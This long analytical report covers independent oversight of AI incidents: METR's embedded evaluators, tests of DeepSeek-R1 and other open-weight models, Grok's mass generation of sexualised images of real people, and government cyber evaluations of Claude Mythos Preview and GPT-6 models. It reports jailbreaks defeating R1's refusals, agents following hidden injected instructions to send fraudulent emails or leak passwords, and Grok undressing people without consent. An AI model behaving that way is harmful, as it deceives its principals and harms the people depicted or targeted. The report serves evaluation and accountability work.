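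*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues against the whole idea, on the grounds that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies and no authority except what Anthropic could revoke. METR discloses the ties, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some employees of AI developers. The point about authority is the most serious. Anthropic compares the METR team to bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal authority. An evaluator who can stay only as long as the company agrees may hesitate to publish something damaging.

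Even so, the Anthropic arrangement is an improvement for rapid response. The METR team already has passes, laptops and contacts, so it would not need to negotiate access on the day of an incident. Its remit covers incidents as well as general risks. Working inside the company also lets an evaluator learn much more. METR refers readers of its Mythos 5.2 test to its later study of how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, because that study drew on much more internal information.

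OpenAI's arrangements would be harder to use in an emergency. Each team has a set topic, and an incident could easily fall outside it. The ban on publishing results about internal models would prevent Transluce from reporting on an incident that involved only such a model. An emergency clause would be a fairly simple fix for both problems if it widened a team's access when an incident occurs and let the team publish a first finding with only dangerous details removed.

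### Staff and money

METR seems to have enough money. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, according to its list of updates. It plans to fund investigations of AI incidents, among other projects.

Britain started the body that became AISI with £100 million in 2023, and the US Congress allotted CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. Donors have committed about seven times the American figure to METR, although they may spread the money over several years. Both government figures are too old to show what either institute can spend now.

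Hiring is slower than fundraising. By June METR had recruited researchers from leading doctoral programmes, moved some contractors into permanent jobs and found an experienced chief operating officer. It now has to supply people for teams inside two companies while continuing to test new models and review developers' risk reports. AISI, CAISI and the developers also want people with much the same skills. Rules against conflicts of interest narrow the field further. OpenAI's programme has cool-off periods, and Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

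New staff also need time to learn how to handle confidential models safely. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which covered only public models, and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. An evaluator with deeper access to unreleased models will be a more attractive target, so some of the new money must be spent on security.

METR staff have previously said that developers' reluctance to share access limited their work more than their own capacity did. That may be changing at Anthropic, where six people now have extensive access. If two serious incidents happened in the same week, a shortage of people could quickly become the main constraint.

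## DeepSeek-R1: a surprising model that anyone could download

When anyone can download a model, an evaluator can test it without an agreement with the developer. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers, and published its parameters under a licence that let anyone use and change them. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics contest, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI kept o1's parameters private and charged about 27 times as much as DeepSeek for the same amount of output.

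On 27 January, a week after the release, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, calls this the biggest one-day loss of any company in US stock-market history. Investors worried that good models might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. The release also troubled officials in Washington, who had restricted chip exports to keep Chinese developers behind. DeepSeek had trained the model on H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with an early version of those rules.

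### What DeepSeek had already published

Much of this could have been known beforehand. Stanford HAI notes that keen analysts had followed DeepSeek and that AI scientists already knew some of its methods, although those in the wider American debate did not expect its success.

DeepSeek described the main training method in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the better answers more likely. Each answer's adjustment depends on its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer then gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Earlier methods needed a second large model to estimate how good an answer was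 likely to be. This method doesn't, which saves a lot of computing.

On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online and promised to release the parameters of the finished model. In late December it published V3, the model R1 was built on, with a report on its training. According to the report, the final training run took 2.788 million processor-hours, which cost $5.576 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Anyone who read these announcements could have expected a cheap, open reasoning model early in 2025, but not known exactly how good it would be.

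### The first eleven days

DeepSeek released R1's parameters and a paper but not the training data or code, so researchers who wanted to check the method had to rebuild it. On 24 January Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, announced a small version called TinyZero. Pan's group trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a number puzzle, and the model learned to check and revise its attempts. The computing cost less than $30.

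A day later a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published a larger experiment. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 8,000 mathematics problems, using a simple rule to score the final answers. The model's score on a standard test of 500 problems rose from 52% to 77%. The team had been working on the idea before R1 came out, which helps explain how it published on day five.

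On 29 January, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests abstract reasoning, published independent benchmark results for R1. It used 100 puzzles that it does not publish, so DeepSeek is very unlikely to have trained on them. R1 scored 15.8%, while OpenAI's o1 scored about 20% at its lowest effort setting and 35% at its highest. R1 came close to o1's lowest score, which was impressive for the price, but it did not match o1 as its mathematics scores had suggested it would.

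The same day, the security company Wiz reported that DeepSeek had left a database of chat histories and access keys open on the internet. DeepSeek closed it quickly. Much of the commentary missed that the fault was in the company's online service and did not expose people running R1 on their own machines.

On 31 January researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1's safeguards. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and used an automated method to find wordings that would get past the model's refusals. The method succeeded on all 50, for less than $50 in total. With a sample that small, the true rate was probably at least 93%. The same method succeeded 26% of the time against an early version of o1 and 96% of the time against Meta's largest Llama model. R1 was therefore much less protected than o1 but hardly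 worse than an American open-weight model already in wide use. Cisco sells AI security products, so it had some interest in an alarming result.

### Which early claims held up

The $5.6 million figure was correct, but many people mistook it for the cost of building R1. DeepSeek's report had explained that it covered only V3's final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated on 31 January that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in the journal Nature that turning V3 into R1 had cost a further $294,000. The final runs together cost just under $6 million, but a newcomer could not have matched R1 for that sum.

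CAISI's tests of R1 roughly matched one of DeepSeek's reported scores but not another. In a table published in December 2025, CAISI gives R1 72.6% on graduate-level science questions, slightly above the 71.5% DeepSeek had reported. On a test of repairing real software, it gives R1 25.4%, about half of DeepSeek's 49.2%. CAISI has said that its scores on the software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it runs models with different software and limits. That may explain some of R1's 24-point gap, but CAISI's score for GPT-5 was only about 12 points below OpenAI's.

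Many groups confirmed that simple rewards could improve a model's reasoning, although some of the early reproductions were weaker evidence than they looked. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the same Qwen model that the Hong Kong team had used. Its score rose by 29 points when they rewarded correct answers and by 21 points when they gave rewards at random. Random rewards did not have this effect on other model families, so much of the Hong Kong team's gain may have come from something peculiar to Qwen. Dozens of teams had built on Qwen because it was free and good at mathematics, so their agreement was weaker evidence than the number of teams suggested.

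### CAISI's evaluation after 253 days

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, 253 days after R1's release. CAISI says the work responded to the AI Action Plan, which appeared on 23 July. If so, 184 of those days passed before the White House asked for the study. R1 came out on the day President Trump took office, and the institute spent the following months waiting for a new name and new instructions.

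By then R1 was no longer DeepSeek's best model. CAISI tested R1, its May update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1 against four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of them and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. One American model also cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

The differences in security were larger. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. CAISI also hid instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American ones to follow these instructions, and in simulations some sent fraudulent emails or passed on stolen passwords. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

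Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objects that the report contains no evidence of malicious code, hidden backdoors or stolen data. Hartford makes and releases modified AI models and so has a stake in open weights, but the objection is sound. A model that strangers can easily trick is a poor choice for handling a company's email, but that weakness does not show that DeepSeek sabotaged it.

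The word "dominates" also depended on which models were compared. CAISI's later table includes gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and V3.1 beat it on six of eight benchmarks, losing only on the two hacking tests. For a user who needed to run a model privately, V3.1 was often the better choice. The cost finding did not hold for DeepSeek's later V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) found to be cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

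Users could also change some of the faults. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. Just Security, which favours restrictions on Chinese AI, accepts that people can inspect open-weight models and run them entirely on American hardware.

### Later models, and a delay of about a month

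CAISI and Britain's AISI have been much faster with later releases.

| Model | Released | Official results | Days from release | What the results covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | CAISI, 30 September 2025 | 253 | Ability, cost, security, censorship |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | CAISI, 12 December 2025 | 36 | Ability, censorship |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI, 1 May 2026 | 30 at most | Ability, cost |
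| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | CAISI, 17 July 2026 | 31 | Ability, security, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026 | 7 | Hacking only |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | CAISI, 17 September 2026 | 34 | Hacking |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | AISI, 8 December 2026 | 38 to 68 | Hacking |

Nearly all of the improvement had come by December 2025. Since then the delay has usually been about a month, though one result came much sooner. Testing takes up most of that month, but not all of it. For example, CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and published it nine days later.

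CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what the work involves. CAISI downloaded the parameters from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. Leaving out a prompt that Z.ai recommends lowered the mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. CAISI then added tests of its own that no developer had seen.

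Those private tests are the best reason to wait for an official result. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, while CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results. To combine the results, it gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance of success as 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so on a task where V4 Pro had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

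The seven-day result for Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows what testers give up for speed. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes tested the model before Moonshot had released its parameters, and the way it was hosted limited which tests they could run. They based its overall hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They also ran it ten times on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack once. Because an attacker can keep trying, that single success probably mattered more to defenders than the average.

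AISI has been slower to publish on its own. It tested open-weight models released between January and September 2025 but kept the results internal until July 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that those models had trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months at hacking, and that the gap had since narrowed to 4 to 7 months. Defenders could have used the 6-to-10-month figure in 2025, since the gap is roughly how long they have to prepare before a new hacking ability becomes available without safeguards.

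### Many testers and no recall

Because anyone could download R1, a student, a university team, a nonprofit and several companies could start work within days, without asking DeepSeek or one another. Nobody assigned them topics. Several security companies tested whether R1 would answer harmful requests, which is easy to do and attracts news coverage. Far fewer published anything on whether its answers would help someone make a biological weapon, arguably a more important question for a government. In early February 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said on a podcast that a DeepSeek model had done worse than almost any other in a test of this kind, but he did not identify the model or give figures that others could check.

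The same thing happened with GLM-5.3 in 2026. At least four groups published tests of its hacking ability:

- CAISI, on 17 September, found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking.
- Anthropic followed on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models.
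- The security firm Irregular found that it could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
- Japan's AI Safety Institute, on 30 October, measured more than twice its predecessor's ability to write attack code, as the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported.

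All four tests came too late to affect the release, though four are still better than one, especially when one comes from a competitor. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai warned on 14 August that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the parameters for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. CAISI published about 20 days after that period ended. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that official testers can produce a useful first finding in a week, so they could have given Z.ai one while it still controlled the model. Z.ai might have ignored it, but the company had said it was working on the problem.

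Once a model's parameters are public, no one can recall them, whatever researchers later find. Italy's data-protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app ten days after R1's release, but it could do nothing about copies on private machines. Users can also remove a model's refusals. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 in that state, so its safeguard results understate how much help a determined attacker could get. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's first evaluation. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy were using Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use was hard to track. An agency that discovered a serious flaw in one of these models would have no list of users to warn.

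## Grok's sexualised images: measuring a harm from outside

Outsiders could study DeepSeek-R1 closely because they could download it. They couldn't download Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, but many of the images it generated were public. Grok has an account on the social network X, which xAI also owned. A user could reply to somebody else's photo and ask the account to alter it, and the altered photo appeared under the original post.

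In late December 2025, many users began asking Grok to undress or sexualise real people in photos, often without their consent. Most of the people in the photos were women, and some were children. Interest soared on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

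### The first count, on 5 January

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, published the first large analysis five days after Musk's post. On 2 January it collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok's account and 20,000 images the account had posted between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering either set by content. It then used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether they were in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini.

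*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reported that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of these showed people who appeared to be women. Gemini classified 2% of all the images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Most of those were not sexualised. Bouchaud reviewed them by hand and found 30 (0.15% of the sample) that showed young women or girls in minimal attire.

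Bouchaud also checked 100 images by hand and got much the same proportions as Gemini. With only 100 images, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so this check would have revealed large errors in Gemini's classifications but not a slight bias.

On 7 January Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported another count, a 24-hour analysis by Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images of real people). The same day the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR) collected an hour of requests to Grok, and its *Grok’d* found that 72% of 1,625 requests concerned women. CIR had searched by keyword, because X limits how much data outsiders can download, so its figures describe abusive requests and not everything people asked for. Its most useful finding was that over half the requests used similar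 or repeated wording, which X could easily have blocked.

The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which studies online hate and disinformation, published the largest estimates on 22 January.

| Analysis | Published | What it examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 5 January | 20,000 images, 25 December–1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Genevieve Oh | 7 January | Images posted over 24 hours | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour |
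| The New York Times | 22 January | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 22 January | 20,000 images, 29 December–8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million in 11 days |

None of these groups needed X's cooperation, but they needed to be able to collect posts. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into such images by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study that collected data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

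### From 20,000 images to three million

CCDH drew its 20,000 images at random. According to Red Hot Cyber, CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each image was photorealistic and sexualised, and to estimate the person's age. An image counted as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

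The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample, or 64.975%, were sexualised. CCDH put the total number of images at about 4.6 million, and its results imply a more exact figure of 4,621,334. Multiplying that figure by the sexualised share gives an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X.

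Sampling error hardly affects this total. The standard error of the share is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000), or about 0.0034, so the 95% margin is roughly 0.7 percentage points, which changes the total by about 30,000 images in either direction.

Classification errors matter far more. If the model catches a fraction s of the sexualised images and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, the true share is (0.65 − f) / (s − f). If it caught every sexualised image but wrongly flagged 10% of the others, the true share would be 61% and the total 2.8 million. If it missed 10% of the sexualised images but raised no false alarms, the total would be 3.3 million.

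The estimate for children is much more fragile. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which scales up to 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. If the model had wrongly flagged one in 400 of the sampled images, about 50 of the 101 would be mistakes and the estimate would fall by half. Checking the hundred or so flagged images by hand is practical and would remove many false alarms, but it would not find images the model had missed. Reviewers would also find it hard to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old by eye.

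CCDH's 65% and the Times's 41% differ mostly because the two organisations counted different things. The Times counted only women. If about 81% of CCDH's sexualised images showed women, as in Bouchaud's sample, leaving out the rest would lower 65% to 53%, closing half the gap. The Times also describes its estimate as conservative. It examined 26 times as many images as CCDH, but a larger sample does not determine what should count as sexualised.

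CCDH did not examine the original photos or the requests, as Particle News notes, so it could not tell who had consented. Its estimate of three million counts sexualised images whether or not the person shown consented, and would include Musk's picture of himself. The number made without consent is smaller by an unknown amount.

### Which regulators used the figures

The first regulators began asking questions without waiting for research, because anyone could see examples of the images on X. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, after two members of parliament raised the matter. On 5 January, the day AI Forensics published, Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X and gave it four days to explain itself. The same day, a European Commission spokesman told reporters that the images were "illegal" and "appalling", according to Fortune (2026). Ofcom (2026) opened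 a formal investigation on 12 January, citing "deeply concerning reports" but no particular study.

California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, nine days after AI Forensics published its research, and cited the finding about 20,000 images in the announcement, as Engadget's *California is investigating Grok over AI-generated CSAM and nonconsensual deepfakes* reported. The attorney general's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* cites the figure again to support the claim that the abuse was happening on a large scale, which a handful of screenshots could not have shown.

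The estimates of 22 January came too late for these decisions and for X's main changes, but they came before the European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January and the UK's data-protection regulator opened one on 3 February.

None of this produced a quick ruling. Ofcom's investigation was still open on 14 October, 275 days after it began, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026). Before deciding, Ofcom must let X respond to any provisional findings. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the European Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December either. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, and Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual reports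 without assessing Grok.

### X's changes and the retests

On 8 or 9 January, X first limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying subscribers. About a week later, X said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing.

AI Forensics then repeated its count and reported on 20 January, in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), that the share of images showing minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Before the subscription rule, verified users had requested 22% of the images, so the rule could have cut the total number by nearly four-fifths without necessarily changing the share that was sexualised. The fall in that share suggests that X had also begun filtering requests before it announced the second change on 15 January.

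The filters were narrow. The Times found that the public account mostly stopped producing bikini pictures but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, a reporter at The Verge tested Grok on photos of himself and found that it still readily undressed men. It did this for free, and the website did not require an account.

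Testers had to submit requests themselves to find out what Grok's own app and website still allowed, because counting public posts would not have revealed it. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters did this, often telling Grok that the person in the photo had not consented. Malwarebytes reports that 45 of 55 requests produced sexualised images in the first round, and 29 of 43 did five days later. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical requests.

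The rate fell from 82% to 67% between the rounds, but with so few requests the difference could be due to chance. Three competitors refused such requests, so refusing them was technically possible. The test cannot measure how many people were making such requests on Grok.

Ofcom planned an audit for February and March using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). Its October update on the case does not mention the results. Journalists continued to find problems. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of well-known women on Grok's website in June, and that the images disappeared soon afterwards.

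### Fast reactions, country by country

By 12 January, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. India demanded compliance reports, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* argues that governments reacted within days, but each acted alone under its own laws and timetable. xAI could therefore block the function where it was illegal and leave it available elsewhere. The essay attributes the uncoordinated response to a lack of channels for joint action rather than a lack of concern, and proposes that national AI safety institutes exchange data on cross-border incidents within 24 to 48 hours.

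The essay argues that agreement should have been easy in this case, despite American free-speech law, because no country protects child sexual abuse material.

The argument is right about the patchwork, but it is an overstatement that nobody effectively stopped the abuse. X announced limits on the public account for all users, and the flood of images there had largely subsided by mid-January. The function survived mainly on Grok's app and website, where the problem was often a gap in national law. On 3 February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. When a chatbot makes images without searching the internet, the UK's Online Safety Act generally covers them only if they are pornographic or users can share them with one another through the service. AI Forensics described a similar gap in the EU's platform law.

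Sharing data faster would not have closed either gap, because regulators already knew what was happening. New laws might close them, and an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, eleven months after the first count. Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing existing ones. That criticism is fair for the EU's handling of X itself but weaker for a website that the platform law did not cover.

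### What public posts could not show

The largest unknown was how people used Grok in private. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 conversations with Grok outside X and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, far more explicit than anything the public account was posting. The group passed images of suspected minors to French regulators. But nobody outside the company could say how typical those conversations were, or how many private conversations there had been in total.

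Public posts also gave only indirect evidence about consent. Bouchaud found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, and that nearly all of those replies were to someone else's original post. Those figures cover every kind of request, including ordinary questions. Roughly a quarter or more of the posts asked for an image, although AI Forensics' follow-up describes all 50,000 as image requests. The number of images also doesn't establish the number of victims, since users could alter one person's photos many times.

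The evidence is hard for other researchers to check. AI Forensics kept examples of the worst images but would not share them publicly, to avoid further harm. UK law bans possession of sexual images of children, including computer-generated ones, and since 6 February has also made it illegal to create, or ask for, intimate images of adults without their consent. Researchers can publish their counts, classification rules and error rates instead, and adults can test a system on photos of themselves.

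A sample of posts also could not show what xAI knew, when it knew it, or whether anyone had proposed safeguards and been overruled. Internal documents gave reporters part of the answer, and according to Vergnolle suggested that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A fuller answer would require the kind of access to company records that outside investigators later got at OpenAI, or a regulator's power to demand documents. Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information the week after opening its case. On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Its investigation was still undecided in early December, less than a month before that deadline.

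## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump in hacking ability under restricted access

Outsiders could see very little of Claude Mythos Preview, whereas they could count Grok's images because those were public. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the company did not plan to release it generally. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before other developers built similar models.

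Anthropic published a 244-page model card, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes was the company's first for a model it was not selling. Most researchers could read about the model but not test it.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then work out how to exploit it, for instance to crash the program or take over the machine. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at both steps.

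The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Developers had repaired the flaws in these three examples before Anthropic described them.

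Anthropic was more worried about the exploits Claude Mythos Preview could develop than about the flaws themselves. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into working components of an attack and then combine those components into a complete attack. They call this one of the main reasons for not releasing the model generally.

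Outside evidence supports the claim about exploits better than the claim about finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so there was clearly a jump, but its size is uncertain.

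The main evidence of Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws was a surge in reports. Across 21 large organisations, the number of newly catalogued serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were spending far more on looking for flaws, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview produced five reports, only one of which described a real security flaw, of low severity.

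### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its programme for defenders Project Glasswing and named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) shows that approved users could also access the model through Amazon's cloud on the first day.

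Anthropic could move this fast because it already had the model, the computers and the money, and did not need a grant committee's approval. It committed up to $100 million in model usage credits. At the price it set for later use, $125 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), that would pay for up to 800 billion tokens, although the real cost to Anthropic was presumably lower. It also donated $4 million to open-source security, including $2.5 million to two projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Anyone can use and change open-source software for free, and volunteers maintain much of it.

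In its announcement, Anthropic explained its choice of partners only in general terms, saying that they build or maintain software that many other organisations depend on. This is a sensible way to protect the most people quickly, but it favours large technology companies. All 11 named partners are based in the United States, JPMorganChase is the only bank, and none is a university or a public agency. Most hospitals, banks and smaller companies use other people's software, so they had to wait for the partners' fixes. Independent researchers who wanted to check Anthropic's claims had no obvious way to get access, though open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme.

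Access widened over the following months. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined. On 6 October, six months after the launch, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access. Security professionals can apply to join it.

### AISI's first results, and a newer version

Governments disagreed about how alarmed to be but wanted an independent assessment, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Britain's AISI was well placed to provide one because it had early access to Mythos Preview and had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare the new model with older ones.

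AISI published its first results in April, within 23 days of the announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* first covers short exercises in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed any exercise before April 2025.

The harder test was "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

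AISI noted that the network was small and weakly defended, that nobody was trying to stop the attack, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack poorly protected networks by itself once it had a way in. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an industrial site.

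These results were already somewhat out of date because AISI had tested a version from before the launch, and Epoch AI points out that Glasswing's partners received a stronger one on 7 April. AISI published results for a newer version on 13 May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. If Epoch AI is right that the partners had this version, the public waited 36 days for independent results on it. Evaluators should always state which version they tested. If a developer then plans to launch a better one, it should let the evaluator repeat at least the main test first.

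On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed one of the institute's simulated attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 averaged 71% on the hardest short exercises and Mythos Preview averaged 69%. Those exercises may have been too easy to show a difference between the two models. Epoch AI found the partners' version of Mythos Preview well ahead on newer tests of exploits.

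### Five months to build, four days to test

AISI had warned in April that networks without defences would soon be too easy to show which of the best models was more capable. It began building harder ones with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike the earlier networks, it had no weak path for a model to find, and its builders followed many of the practices that security specialists recommend.

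AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| AISI published | Model | Simulated network | Completed attacks | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
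| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve suggest a true success rate of at least 73% under the same conditions. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before.

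Those conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. There were no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Repeating the tests without the error would show how much the extra access helped.

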